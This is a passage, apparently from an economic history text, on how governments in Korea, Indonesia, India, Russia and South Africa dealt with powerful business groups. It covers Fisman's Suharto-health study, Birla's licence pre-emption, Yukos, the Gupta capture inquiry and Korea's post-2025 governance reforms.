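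By the 1990s the government could no longer even keep groups out of new industries. Samsung still wanted to make cars, although the industry already had too many factories. During the 1992 presidential campaign, Samsung promised to build its plant near Pusan, the home town of candidate Kim Young-sam. Kim won and approved the project. Samsung invested more than $1 billion and sold about 60,000 cars, mostly to its own employees. Hanbo, a badly managed steel company, obtained over $6 billion in loans through bribes and political influence before it collapsed in early 1997. The president's son went to jail over the bribes. Kia, the eighth-largest chaebol, got into serious trouble the same year, with debts more than five times its equity. By December Korea needed a rescue from the International Monetary Fund.

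The chaebol still needed loans and official approvals in these years, but the people who could grant or refuse them now competed with each other for the chaebol's money.

### The price of Suharto's health

Suharto had ruled Indonesia since the 1960s, and it was well known in Jakarta which groups were close to him. The value of those connections was much harder to measure. Profits are a poor guide, because a company may spend whatever it gains from a connection on keeping it. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman looked at share prices instead. If investors believed that a company's profits depended on Suharto, its shares should have fallen when he appeared to be ill.

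Fisman measured dependence with an index from the Castle Group, a Jakarta consulting firm. Its consultants had rated how much the profits of each of Indonesia's 25 largest groups depended on political connections, from one (least) to five (most). They gave a five to groups that belonged to Suharto's children or to old allies such as Liem Sioe Liong, and a one to the groups of Julius Tahija and the Bakrie brothers. The index gave Fisman ratings for 79 listed companies.

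He then searched news reports for rumours about Suharto's health and found six episodes between January 1995 and April 1997, each lasting from one day to a few days. In all six, companies with higher ratings did worse, by 0.24 to 0.95 percentage points for each step on the index.

Some rumours were more alarming than others. Fisman measured how seriously investors took each one by how far the whole Jakarta market fell, after subtracting the part that movements in other Asian markets could explain. He combined the six episodes in one equation:

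share return = a + b₁ × dependence + b₂ × market return + b₃ × (market return × dependence)

The last term measures whether a worse rumour does more harm to dependent companies than to others. Fisman estimated b₃ at 0.28. If a rumour made the market fall by an extra 1%, a company's shares fell by a further 0.28 percentage points for each step up the index.

A rumour only makes a leader's death seem more likely, so these falls reflect only part of what the connections were worth. To estimate the full value, Fisman asked investment bankers in August 1997 how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had suddenly died. The most common answer was 20%. With b₁ at −0.19, the loss for each step on the index would have been

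−0.19 + 0.28 × (−20) ≈ −5.8 percentage points.

Four steps separate the least dependent companies from the most dependent, so the most dependent would have lost about 23 percentage points more of their value.

The six episodes are good evidence that connections mattered to investors. Fisman found no sign that dependent companies reacted more strongly than others when Indonesia let its currency float in August 1997 or after sharp falls in the American market, which counts against the explanation that they were just more sensitive to any bad news. The 23-point figure is much less certain. It relies on the bankers' guess and assumes an effect about six times as large as in any episode he observed. The statistical uncertainty in b₃ alone gives a range of roughly 6 to 40 points.

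Fisman found no systematic link between firms' dependence on Suharto and their share prices in the months before his actual fall in May 1998. This result is inconclusive because the currency had collapsed, there were riots, few shares were trading and Suharto's successor was a close ally.

The design also can't show where the value came from. A company might lose a monopoly when its patron died, or it might lose protection from officials who would otherwise demand bribes. In Fisman's data, the most dependent companies paid an average of 15% of their pre-tax profits in tax, compared with 21% for the whole sample, but they earned no more on their assets than the others. Only 14 companies were in that category, so the tax difference is at most weak evidence that they received favours.

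A high rating also does not mean that Suharto could make a group run its business well. The groups with the most to lose from his departure included those of his own children, whom he was unlikely to punish for wasting money.

### How India's licences kept rivals out

India tried to prevent this kind of favouritism by law. Under a 1951 act, a company needed a licence to open a large factory, make a new product or substantially expand an existing factory. The government wanted to direct investment to the industries in its five-year plans, protect small firms and stop a few large family groups, known as business houses, from dominating the economy.

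Mehta (1969) counts 4,794 licences under the second plan, which ran from 1956 to 1961, and 4,560 under the third. In March 1969 a member of parliament read out an official commission's account of how firms sought them (Lok Sabha, *Registration Certificate and Licences to Firms*, 1969). The commission described firms that kept offices in Delhi, flew there repeatedly, gave lavish parties and employed highly paid "contact-men". Large houses could afford this more easily than newcomers.

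The economist R. K. Hazari's interim report to the government, *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* (December 1966), explained how a house could also use licences against its rivals. Suppose the plan called for capacity to make 100,000 tonnes of a chemical a year. Officials normally licensed 10 to 25% more than the target, so they might stop at 120,000 tonnes. A house applies through five of its companies, and three of them receive licences for 40,000 tonnes each. The chemical then goes on a list of products for which officials automatically reject new applications. If the house builds only one of the three plants, the country has a single producer with 40,000 tonnes of capacity, even though the licensed capacity exceeds the target.

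Hazari studied Birla, the second largest house, most closely. It had more than 300 companies. Between 1957 and June 1966 it made 938 applications and won 375 approvals, though Hazari counted some applications more than once because officials had considered them repeatedly. The applications covered almost every industrial product that Indian firms could make, apart from basic steel and electricity. Some of the applicants barely existed as businesses. Manjushree Industries, for example, had a share capital of 5,000 rupees but held licences or preliminary approvals for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning. The largest house, Tata, hardly used the system by comparison, so size alone does not explain Birla's behaviour.

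Hazari was less sure of his conclusion than later accounts suggest. He found 209 approved Birla projects that needed imported machinery but apparently never reached the committee that cleared such imports. That would mean Birla left about half of its licences unused, but he called this a "rash" statement because his records were incomplete. The same committee had cleared 119 Birla projects that were missing from his licensing data. He showed convincingly how a house could block its rivals, but he did not identify any that had been blocked. He called it an "open question" whether Birla's applications kept competitors out, yet on the next page he concluded that they allowed it to "foreclose the market".

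### Inquiries and a monopolies act

A committee under Subimal Dutt investigated further and reported in 1969. The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee (1969)* summarises its findings. Officials had granted a single house several licences for the same industry, often for too much capacity. Houses had also imported machinery to expand beyond their licensed limits, then asked the government to legalise the extra capacity. Public institutions such as the state life insurer had given most of their support to large businesses.

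Business groups disputed the committee's reasoning. The Forum of Free Enterprise's *An Analysis of Dutt Committee Report on Industrial Licensing* (1969) argued that the committee's recommendations did not follow from its evidence. It cited the committee's tables, in which 73 large houses held 23.8% of the licences. But that figure counts a licence for a small workshop the same as one for a cement works. In Hazari's data, large and medium-sized groups received about 30% of private-sector approvals between 1964 and mid-1966, but half of the approved investment.

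Parliament passed the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act in December 1969, and a 1970 policy confined the largest houses mainly to heavy, core and export industries. Neither measure required the houses to divest any businesses. In the Lok Sabha's *Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Bill* (1969) debate, one member complained that merely restricting monopolies by law meant assuming they would continue to exist. The new rules also required the houses to seek more permissions, which made them even more dependent on officials.

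R. C. Dutt, a member of the Monopolies Inquiry Commission of 1965, dissented from its report because the report concentrated on individual products. According to The 1991 Project's *Report of the Monopolies Inquiry Commission (1965), chaired by K. C. Dasgupta*, he thought the commission should have paid more attention to economy-wide concentration, meaning the power of certain business houses across the whole country.

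The government was slow to act against individual houses. In August 1969 it told parliament that the alleged favours to large houses were a matter of public importance and needed a formal inquiry (Lok Sabha, 1969). In April 1972 a minister admitted that the inquiry had not produced even an interim report. In the same exchange, a member of parliament's upper house asserted that Birla was still receiving more licences than anyone else (Rajya Sabha, 1972).

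The large houses' share of the country's corporate wealth grew between 1951 and 1969, then stopped growing while the act restricted them. In 1991 the government abolished most industrial licensing and lifted the special limits on large houses. Their share then fell, though it should have risen quickly if those limits had been the main thing holding them back. Competition from new firms and imports may have restrained the old houses more than the government's restrictions had.

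Individual houses fared very differently. In *The Evolution of Concentrated Ownership in India*, Khanna and Palepu argue that leading families repeatedly used their groups to start new businesses, and that families who did not do this failed. They cite the software industry as an example of what a group could build. Their evidence suggests that the licences did not protect every old house permanently.

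Political favours continued after licensing ended. A study reported by Counterview (2026) found that the share of broad industries with strong competition rose from 28% in 2001 to 47% in 2020, but most sectors that were highly concentrated in 2001 remained so. The study attributes this lasting concentration partly to tariffs, privileged access to finance and the government's choice of certain groups as "national champions".

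### Why the power to ruin gave so little control

A government's threat to ruin a company works only if the government is willing to carry it out. In Korea, doing so would have caused the government more harm as the groups grew and took on more debt, so it could destroy Kukje but could not make Hyundai and Daewoo merge their car businesses. The failed mergers are the best evidence from the three countries that a government could not discipline its groups, because the government openly tried to force the mergers and failed.

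In Indonesia the obstacle was more likely a lack of will. Suharto could have withdrawn his favour from any group, but the groups that relied on it most enriched his family and friends. Malaysia's government may have had a similar motive when it restricted the movement of money across its borders during the Asian financial crisis, which might have bankrupted badly run groups. *Cronyism and Capital Controls* finds evidence that the restrictions were "a screen behind which favored firms could be supported".

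India's officials could easily refuse a licence, but refusing a newcomer protected the house that had applied first. They rarely checked what a house had done with the licences it already held. A rule that cancelled unused licences after two years would have hurt Birla without closing any factories. The government needed a modest penalty like this, and officials with the time and independence to impose it.

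Korea's export targets came closest to providing this kind of discipline. The government could reduce a group's next loan without bankrupting the group, and exports depended partly on foreign buyers whom the group could not influence with political donations. But the targets' effectiveness depended on how well officials checked the figures, and those officials answered to a president who was collecting money from the same groups.

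## State capture in Russia and South Africa, 1990s to 2022

The governments of Korea, Indonesia and India could each threaten the groups they had helped build. Russia's government in the 1990s was much weaker. It was selling state companies and writing basic commercial laws at the same time, and a few businessmen influenced both. Within about ten years they had lost that influence to the president. In South Africa, groups that had dominated the stock exchange for decades broke themselves up in the 1990s. A family with a far smaller business then gained influence over cabinet posts and the largest state companies.

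### Asking firms who buys the laws

In the summer of 1999, interviewers for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development visited about 3,000 firms in 20 formerly communist countries. Managers were unlikely to admit to bribery, so the interviewers asked about "firms in your line of business". *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture* (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000) describes the method.

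Hellman and colleagues then built an index of state capture from six of the questions, adding two more countries. Managers rated how much their business suffered from the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal court decisions and commercial court decisions. They also rated the effects of illicit party donations and of the central bank's mishandling of funds. The index is the average share of firms that reported a significant effect. For example, if 30% of firms complained about votes, 30% about decrees and 15% about each of the other four practices, the index would be

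(30 + 30 + 4 × 15) ÷ 6 = 20.

This measure counts the firms that capture hurts, and that number may have little to do with how many firms engage in it. One powerful monopoly could do more damage than dozens of small firms bidding against each other. The survey therefore also identified "captor" firms. In *Intervention, corruption and capture*, Hellman and Schankerman (2000) classed a firm as a captor if it reported at least "sometimes" making unofficial payments to influence new laws or regulations.

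In high-capture countries, which included Russia and Ukraine, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms. But business as a whole grew less than half as fast there as in low-capture countries, according to Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition*. Captors were also more than five times as likely as other firms to report that their property rights had become more secure. Most captors were new private companies. Large, older firms with formal ties to the state had usually inherited their influence and did not need to buy it.

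These findings all rest on what managers chose to tell interviewers. Hellman and colleagues concede in a footnote that the index depends on firms' speculation about what other firms do, and they consider the captors' own admissions more reliable. They also checked whether managers in some countries complain more than in others. Managers' ratings of their telephone service closely matched the number of telephone lines per person, and their worries about the exchange rate matched how much it had moved. But managers who rate their telephone service accurately may still lie about bribes. The growth figures have a different problem, since firms that were already growing fast could better afford to buy a law.

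Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev studied capture in Russia's regions using laws instead of interviews. As Kaufmann describes it, they counted the regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 that gave a particular firm special treatment. They treated a region as more captured if a few firms received most of these favours. Firms with political power performed better, while capture hurt firms without it and slowed the growth of small business. These results agree with the managers' survey answers, which is the best reason to trust the survey's main finding.

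Belarus and Uzbekistan also had low capture scores, although they were two of the least reformed countries in the survey. Hellman and colleagues thought this was probably because private firms there were too weak to capture the state. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a state is honest.

### Loans for shares

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election the following June that the Communists seemed likely to win. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that banks lend money to the government and take shares in state companies as security. If the government did not repay, as everyone expected, the banks could sell the shares.

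The government let banks that wanted the shares run the auctions. Potanin's bank managed the sale of a 38% stake in Norilsk Nickel, one of the world's largest nickel producers, with a minimum bid of $170 million. It disqualified a rival's bid of $355 million and won with $170.1 million. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, took control of the oil company Yukos in a similar way, and Boris Berezovsky and his junior partner Roman Abramovich acquired the oil company Sibneft.

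The bankers had a stake in Yeltsin's re-election, because they would not fully own the shares until after the vote and a Communist president would probably have cancelled the deals. Berezovsky had great influence over the main television channel, ORT, and another banker, Vladimir Gusinsky, owned its chief private rival, NTV. Both channels supported Yeltsin's campaign. After he won, Potanin became a deputy prime minister and Berezovsky joined the country's Security Council. Berezovsky boasted to the Financial Times that seven bankers controlled half of the economy, which was a great exaggeration.

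*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) shows that most of Russia's largest owners got their companies outside these auctions. Some were Soviet managers who turned control of their factories into ownership. Others had made money as traders in the late 1980s, when the same goods had both a regulated price and a much higher market price, and used it to buy companies in ordinary privatisation sales. Several of these owners had tried to bid for the loans-for-shares stakes and were excluded. But the auction winners got some of the very largest companies by running the sale themselves.

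### What the oligarchs owned

Guriev and Rachinsky used a World Bank project that traced who controlled about 1,700 large firms in the summer of 2003, following ownership through more than 500 intermediate companies. The 22 largest private Russian owners or partnerships accounted for 42% of the jobs and 39% of the sales in the sample. They had 72% of the oil industry's sales and 80% of aluminium's, but almost none of natural gas, which the state still controlled. The sample covered only the biggest firms in the biggest industries, so their shares of the whole economy were smaller. The ten largest owners held 60% of the stock market, slightly more than the ten largest families held in Indonesia under Suharto.

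These groups differed from the pyramids of Japan or the United States. An oligarch typically held 79% of a company he controlled, so the control wedge was small. Courts protected outside shareholders so badly that the controlling owners had squeezed them out, as Khodorkovsky and Potanin were still doing in 1999. Only four of the 22 had major assets in unrelated industries.

Most of the oligarchs sold oil or metals on world markets, where they could not set prices. Carmakers were the exception, and they are the clearest case of capture in the study. Russian cars cost $4,000 to $8,000, and new import barriers let their makers charge the buyers of these cheap cars $2,000 to $4,000 more than they otherwise could have. The head of the largest carmaker had served as first deputy prime minister in the 1990s, and the industry's lobbying helped keep Russia out of the World Trade Organization.

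The oligarchs may nevertheless have run their companies well. Guriev and Rachinsky measured productivity growth at about 1,000 industrial firms between 2001 and 2002, counting only the sales growth that extra workers and equipment would not explain. Productivity at the oligarchs' firms grew by about 8 percentage points more than at firms with other private Russian owners. For foreign-owned firms, the gap was 11 points.

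But this result is for a single year. There was no significant difference in earlier years, and in 2001 the oligarchs' firms had been less productive than others. The oligarchs could have bought firms that were about to improve, or their political connections could have raised sales. Braguinsky, in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, objects that the study covers only 22 groups, mostly at a single point in time. The results count against the view that the oligarchs only stripped assets, but they are too limited to show that concentrated ownership was good for Russia.

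### Yukos

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and moved against television first. Prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for several days that June, and he agreed to give up his media companies to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom in return for his freedom. Berezovsky left the country and lost his share of ORT.

On July 28, 2000, Putin met Russia's leading businessmen and reminded them that they had largely formed the state themselves and so should not "blame the mirror". Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* opens with this remark. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, Putin offered to leave the privatisations alone if the oligarchs paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him. The bargain could not be put in writing, but a week later 57% of Russians told pollsters they knew about it.

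Khodorkovsky, the richest of them, criticised corruption in Putin's administration and gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003. The tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos, and in December 2004 the government auctioned the company's main oil-producing subsidiary to pay part of the bill. A company that had existed for about two weeks bought the subsidiary for $9.35 billion. Within days, the state oil company Rosneft, whose chairman was a senior aide to Putin, bought that company, and it later took most of the rest of Yukos. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that the main purpose of the tax claims had been to bankrupt Yukos and transfer its assets to the state. It awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

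Korea's president could destroy Kukje but could not make Hyundai give up its car business. Putin destroyed Yukos, the most valuable company in Russia. He went ahead even as investors took money out of the country and Yukos shares lost about four-fifths of their value. But an oil field keeps producing when its owner is in prison, and Yukos did not owe the state's banks the kind of debts that made Korea's largest groups so dangerous to bankrupt.

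Guriev and Rachinsky call the outcome an ironic form of "political antitrust", meaning policy that limits the political power of big business rather than its market share. Guriev later recommended political antitrust as a response to oligarchs in general, but the Yukos case seems a poor example of it. The American law of 1935 applied to every utility group and let owners argue their case in court before companies were sold to scattered shareholders. Putin's government chose one owner because of his politics and gave his assets to the state, and nobody outside the Kremlin gained power as a result.

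The other owners became weaker too, because their property was no safer than Khodorkovsky's. In a 2003 poll, 88% of Russians thought all large fortunes were illegal in origin, and 77% wanted at least a partial review of privatisation. A final settlement, such as a one-off tax in exchange for secure title, would have ended both the uncertainty and the government's hold over the owners. Without one, officials could ask the owners for money. When the Kremlin renovated a palace near St Petersburg in 2003, oligarchs "donated" $10 million each. The renovation cost $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million.

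Guriev and Rachinsky hoped that Putin might restrain his officials. Instead the state bought more of the oil industry, including Sibneft in 2005 and the large producer TNK-BP in 2013, after which state companies pumped over half of the country's oil. Markus, a scholar of Russian business, sorts the country's richest people by how close they are to power, starting with Putin's friends. In April 2022 the banker Oleg Tinkov condemned the invasion of Ukraine. He then sold his stake in the bank he had founded to Potanin's company, and said he had been forced to sell for about 3% of what the stake was worth.

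A similar survey today might find less capture in Russia, for the same reason the 1999 survey found little in Belarus. Russia after 2003 fits the wider definition of state capture, in which politicians can be the captors, much better than the original definition.

### Anglo American breaks itself up

Anglo American, South Africa's largest business group, began as a gold-mining company that Ernest Oppenheimer founded in 1917. By the 1980s, it and its sister company De Beers also had interests in coal, steel, paper, cars, beer, banking and newspapers. By the usual estimates, the companies Anglo American controlled made up more than half the value of the Johannesburg Stock Exchange at the peak, and about two-fifths in 1994. Together with a handful of other groups, including the insurers Sanlam and Old Mutual and the Rembrandt tobacco group, it controlled more than four-fifths.

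Government policy had helped to produce this concentration. Exchange controls made it hard to invest profits abroad, so mining groups bought whatever was for sale at home. Many businesses came up for sale in the 1980s, when foreign companies left because of apartheid. Anglo, for example, became the leading shareholder in what had been Barclays' South African bank.

The African National Congress (ANC) had promised since 1955 to transfer the mines, banks and "monopoly industry" to the people. After leaving prison in 1990, Nelson Mandela repeated that nationalisation was ANC policy. By the 1994 election the party had moved to a milder programme that included strict antitrust law and discouraged pyramids and interlocking directorships. No law ever required Anglo to break up. Two other groups, Gencor and Barlow Rand, had already split themselves up in 1993.

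Anglo followed in 1995 by splitting its subsidiary Johannesburg Consolidated Investment into three and selling control of two parts to black-led investor groups. In 1999 it moved its main listing to London, which required the finance minister's permission. Investors there wanted a mining company, and over the next decade Anglo sold or spun off its banking, paper, sugar and steel interests. Its share of the Johannesburg exchange fell to roughly a fifth.

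It is hard to say how much of this was political. Anglo's managers had reason to make themselves a smaller target, but the end of sanctions and looser exchange controls would have pushed them the same way, because they could finally invest abroad. Foreign fund managers also disliked conglomerates, as American investors had in the 1980s. As in America, economy-wide concentration fell, while many of the separated companies continued to dominate their industries. Ownership spread less than the ANC had hoped. Many of the new black-led groups had borrowed to buy their shares, and several lost heavily when the market fell in 1998.

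### The Guptas

Atul Gupta came to South Africa from India in 1993 and started a computer business, where his brothers Ajay and Rajesh joined him. The family later added mines, a newspaper and a television channel, but its businesses were never close to the size of Anglo American. Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018, was a friend of the family, and his son Duduzane was a partner in several of its companies.

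In 2016 the Public Protector, an official who investigates misconduct in government, reported on the Gupta family's influence and required Zuma to appoint a judicial inquiry. Judge Raymond Zondo led the inquiry, which heard more than 300 witnesses between 2018 and 2021 and published its findings in parts during 2022. Hellman and Kaufmann sent it a submission on state capture but declined to judge the South African case, which they had not studied. The case fits the term's current, looser sense, which Ismail (2025) describes as close collusion between the executive and a few wealthy businesspeople. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing, and the inquiry's findings are not criminal verdicts.

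The Commission traced how the family's influence worked:

- **Appointments.** In 2010 Zuma replaced the minister in charge of state companies, and the new minister changed their boards. The boards then chose executives who favoured the Guptas. Deputy finance minister Mcebisi Jonas testified that one of the brothers offered him the finance ministry and R600 million in October 2015. He refused. Six weeks later Zuma dismissed the finance minister and appointed a little-known member of parliament, whom he had to replace after four days because the currency was collapsing.
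- **Procurement.** The rail company Transnet agreed to pay about R54 billion for 1,064 locomotives, after an initial estimate of R38.6 billion. A Chinese supplier passed about a fifth of its contract value to companies linked to the Guptas.
- **Media.** The head of government communications, Themba Maseko, testified that Ajay Gupta told him to direct the state's advertising budget to the family's newspaper. Maseko refused and lost his post.

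The purchase of the Optimum coal mine in 2016 combined the first two. The Guptas' mining company was about R600 million short of the price, and banks refused to lend it the money. That same evening, a committee of Eskom, the state electricity company, approved a R659 million payment to the mining company for coal it had not yet delivered.

The Commission linked about R57 billion of state spending to capture, nearly all of it at Transnet and Eskom, and found that at least R15 billion went to the Gupta companies. The R57 billion was spread over several years and equalled only about 1% of one year's national output. That figure leaves out the harm to institutions, including the tax authority, where the Commission found that Zuma and the consulting firm Bain had planned a damaging reorganisation.

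The state had already concentrated the spending, so whoever chose a few ministers and executives could steer the budgets of a national railway and an electricity company. The Guptas therefore did not need to dominate the economy. Their incentives were also worse than those in any pyramid. The Bronfmans had at least a tiny stake in the company at the bottom of their pyramid, while the Guptas owned none of Transnet and lost nothing directly when it overpaid. Size made Anglo and Khodorkovsky's group important to governments but did not give them control over appointments. Anglo was far wealthier than the Guptas but had to ask a minister for permission to move its listing, and Khodorkovsky went to prison despite his $24 billion.

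### Who stopped it, and who paid

Institutions outside the president's control did much to end the Guptas' influence. Courts upheld the Public Protector's powers, and journalists published a huge cache of the family's emails in 2017. The four largest banks closed the family's accounts in 2016 and kept them closed despite pressure from a committee of ministers. These banks were part of the old concentration of South African business. Their size probably helped them resist, but it also meant that four boards could shut almost anyone out of the economy. The ANC forced Zuma to resign in February 2018.

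Punishment has been slower. Zuma went to jail in 2021 for refusing to testify before the Commission, and more than 350 people died in the riots that followed. Police in Dubai arrested Atul and Rajesh Gupta in June 2022, but a court there refused to extradite them. The first major trial linked to the family, over R24.9 million from a provincial farm project, ended in acquittals in 2023, but an appeal court set these aside in 2025 and allowed a new trial. A judge removed a case against Eskom's former acting chief executive from the court roll because prosecutors had taken too long. By the end of 2025, none of the three Gupta brothers had stood trial in South Africa.

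Prosecutors have recovered more from foreign companies that did business with the captured state firms. The Swiss engineering company ABB agreed in 2022 to pay R2.5 billion over its Eskom contracts, and the German software company SAP agreed to a R2.2 billion settlement in 2024. McKinsey's African branch admitted that year to bribery at Transnet and Eskom, and the firm agreed to pay about $122 million in a joint settlement with American and South African authorities. These companies had good reason to settle because they had other customers and licences to protect, while the Guptas had already moved abroad.

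## Reforms in Korea and Israel since 1997

South Africa's largest groups sold off businesses in the 1990s although no law forced them to. The groups in South Korea and Israel showed no sign of doing the same, and both countries passed laws to restrain them. Korea mainly tried to make controlling owners answer to other shareholders, and its largest groups kept growing. Israel limited the chains of ownership, and the number of groups there fell by more than half in about a decade, though the law was only one cause.

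### Korea after the crash

In December 1997, two weeks after Korea accepted a rescue from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), voters elected Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader whom earlier governments had jailed. In January 1998 he persuaded the heads of the largest chaebol to agree to publish clearer accounts, borrow less, concentrate on their main businesses and stop their companies from guaranteeing each other's debts. If a profitable electronics company guarantees the loans of a failing carmaker in its group, the bank has little reason to check whether the carmaker can sell its cars.

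The Korean government told the large groups to reduce their debts to 200% of their equity by the end of 1999. Hamdani and colleagues calculate that group companies' debts fell from about 80% of their assets in the mid-1990s to about 50% in the early 2000s. Measured against equity, debts fell from about 400% (80 ÷ 20) to about 100% (50 ÷ 50). Companies outside the groups also cut their debts, so the target was probably not the only cause.

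A company could also meet the target without repaying any debt. With 400 won of debt and 100 won of equity, it could sell 100 won of new shares and reach a debt-to-equity ratio of 200%. If a sister company bought the shares, the group would be no safer. The government had made such purchases easier in February 1998 by removing a ceiling on how much group companies could invest in other companies. It restored the ceiling in 2001 and abolished it in 2009.

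Daewoo, one of the largest chaebol, did the opposite of what the government wanted by taking over a struggling carmaker and continuing to borrow through 1998. It borrowed increasingly by selling bonds, and investment trusts bought many of them with the public's savings. In the summer of 1999 it collapsed with debts of roughly $80 billion. Its founder, Kim Woo-choong, fled abroad, returned in 2005, went to prison for accounting fraud and other crimes, and received a pardon at the end of 2007. Kim Dae-jung's government let Daewoo fail, although many lenders had assumed that no government would allow a group of its size to collapse. Creditors and public money still kept many of its factories open.

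The government also pressed the groups to swap businesses so that each would have fewer, larger ones. Samsung was to give Daewoo its new car company in return for Daewoo's electronics business, but the deal fell through. The car company went into receivership, and Renault bought it in 2000. LG handed its memory-chip business to Hyundai. The combined chipmaker nearly failed in 2001 and spent a decade under its creditors' control before the SK group bought it in 2012 and renamed it SK hynix.

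Hamdani and colleagues judge that the swaps achieved little and that the groups stayed highly diversified. They add that a successful swap might have made matters worse. When LG left memory chips, for example, Korea had one fewer owner in that industry, and Hyundai's memory-chip business became larger.

### Governance instead of breakup

Kim's government did not try to dismantle the chaebol. No official document sets out exactly what it wanted, but its measures fit the view of reformers and the IMF that families had kept unprofitable companies alive at other shareholders' expense, and that secretive accounts had let them do it. Economists in the 1990s were also paying much more attention to the control wedge and to the legal protection of outside shareholders. If tunnelling was the problem, better boards and accounts might end it while preserving whatever the groups did well. A breakup would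 also have needed buyers, and few Korean companies had money to spend in 1998.

From 2001, half of a large Korean company's directors had to be independent of its management. Parliament later allowed shareholders to bring class actions. Foreign investors, who were harder for a controlling family to influence, held 37% of listed shares in 2006, up from 13% in 1996.

In 1999 the government also lifted a ban on holding companies. Many chaebol were made up of companies that owned shares in each other, and a holding company made this structure visible. Because holding companies can also form pyramids, the law limited the length of the chain by setting a minimum stake at each level, which rose to 100% at the fourth.

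Samsung and the other large groups nevertheless grew much faster than the economy. Between 2001 and 2017 Korea's output rose by about 170% in current prices, while Samsung's assets rose by 570% and Hyundai Motor's by more than 600%. Relative to the economy, Samsung's assets became

6.7 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 2.5

times as large. The ten largest groups had 2.2 times the assets of the next twenty in 2008 and 3.7 times in 2018. Seven of the top ten in 2001 were still there in both later years.

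Most of Samsung's growth came from Samsung Electronics, which sold phones and chips worldwide. The reforms were not designed to prevent such growth, and a company can grow quickly while treating its shareholders well. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether tunnelling declined, but they do show that the reforms failed to reduce economy-wide concentration.

### The Samsung succession

Lee Jae-yong, the founder's grandson, took charge of Samsung after his father's heart attack in 2014, but he owned less than 1% of Samsung Electronics. He owned 23% of another group company, Cheil Industries. In 2015 Cheil merged with Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company that held about 4% of Samsung Electronics. Lee owned no shares in C&T, so he gained if the merger put a low price on it.

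Suppose companies A and B are each worth 100 billion won, and the family owns 40% of A and none of B. In a merger on equal terms, A's shareholders get half of the new company. The family gets 20% of it, worth 40 billion won, exactly what it had before. If the merger values B at only half its worth, A's shareholders get two-thirds. The family's part is then

40% × ⅔ × 200 billion ≈ 53 billion won,

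and the extra 13 billion comes from B's shareholders. This is tunnelling, although no money moves between the companies.

The American fund Elliott, a large C&T shareholder, opposed the merger on these grounds. Korea's public pension fund, which held about 11% of C&T, voted for it. The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast and received 69.5%, so the pension fund's votes decided the outcome.

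In late 2016 it emerged that Samsung had paid for the riding career of the daughter of Choi Soon-sil, a close friend of President Park Geun-hye. Parliament impeached Park that December, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017. That August a court sentenced Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's heir, to five years in prison for bribery and other crimes. An appeal court reduced and suspended the sentence in 2018, but the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing, and in January 2021 Lee went back to prison with a sentence of two and a half years. The judges found that he had paid more than 8 billion won in bribes while seeking the president's help with his succession. He was released on parole that August after serving about a year and a half in all. President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him in 2022, arguing that the economy needed him. Park had received a pardon the year before.

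Prosecutors also charged Lee with manipulating share prices and accounts to push the merger through. A Seoul court acquitted him in February 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in July 2025. The acquittal is consistent with his bribery conviction, because paying a president to help with a merger can be a crime even if the merger itself is legal. Korean law based the terms of a merger between listed companies largely on their recent share prices, and the courts did not find that Lee had illegally influenced those prices.

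Korea's presidents had long been able to ruin a chaebol, and groups had paid to avoid this. By 2022 the courts could imprison the head of the largest group, but the president still thought the country needed him.

### New rules for boards and listings, 2024 to 2026

Until 2025, Korean directors owed a duty of loyalty to their company but not to its shareholders. A merger on bad terms can take value from a company's outside shareholders without costing the company anything, so directors could approve one without breaching that duty. In July 2025, a month after President Lee Jae-myung took office, parliament extended the duty to shareholders. According to the OECD, the board of a listed company has also had to prepare a statement since November 2024 on whether a merger's terms are adequate.

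A second law, in August 2025, dealt with elections to the board. Large listed companies can no longer opt out of cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. Suppose seven seats are open. In an ordinary election a family with 51% of the votes fills all seven. Under cumulative voting each share carries seven votes, and a minority that gives all of them to one person is sure of a seat if it holds more than

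1 ÷ (7 + 1) = 12.5%

of the shares. The law also raised from one to two the number of audit committee members whom shareholders elect separately from other directors. In those elections the largest shareholder and its relatives can vote only 3% of the shares, however many they own.

These measures still rely on outside shareholders to organise and on courts to enforce their rights. Rules that followed in 2026 address the structure of the groups. Park (2026) reports in *Gov't to effectively ban subsidiary listings to protect minority shareholder value* that the government decided in July to bar companies, in principle, from listing a subsidiary created by splitting a business off from a listed parent. Most exceptions need the explicit approval of the parent's shareholders. Listing these subsidiaries had let a family raise money for its best business without giving up control, but it left the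 parent's shareholders one level further from the profits.

SK hynix soon tested how far the rules reached when it considered an American listing for Solidigm, the flash-memory business it had bought from Intel. Lee (2026), in *Solidigm's potential Nasdaq IPO*, explains that the Korean stock exchange has no direct authority over a listing in New York, but regulators could act against SK hynix or delay its filings. By November SK hynix had backed away from the plan. Im (2026), in *Solidigm setback sends warning to Korean firms eyeing Wall Street*, treats this as a warning to other groups with similar plans.

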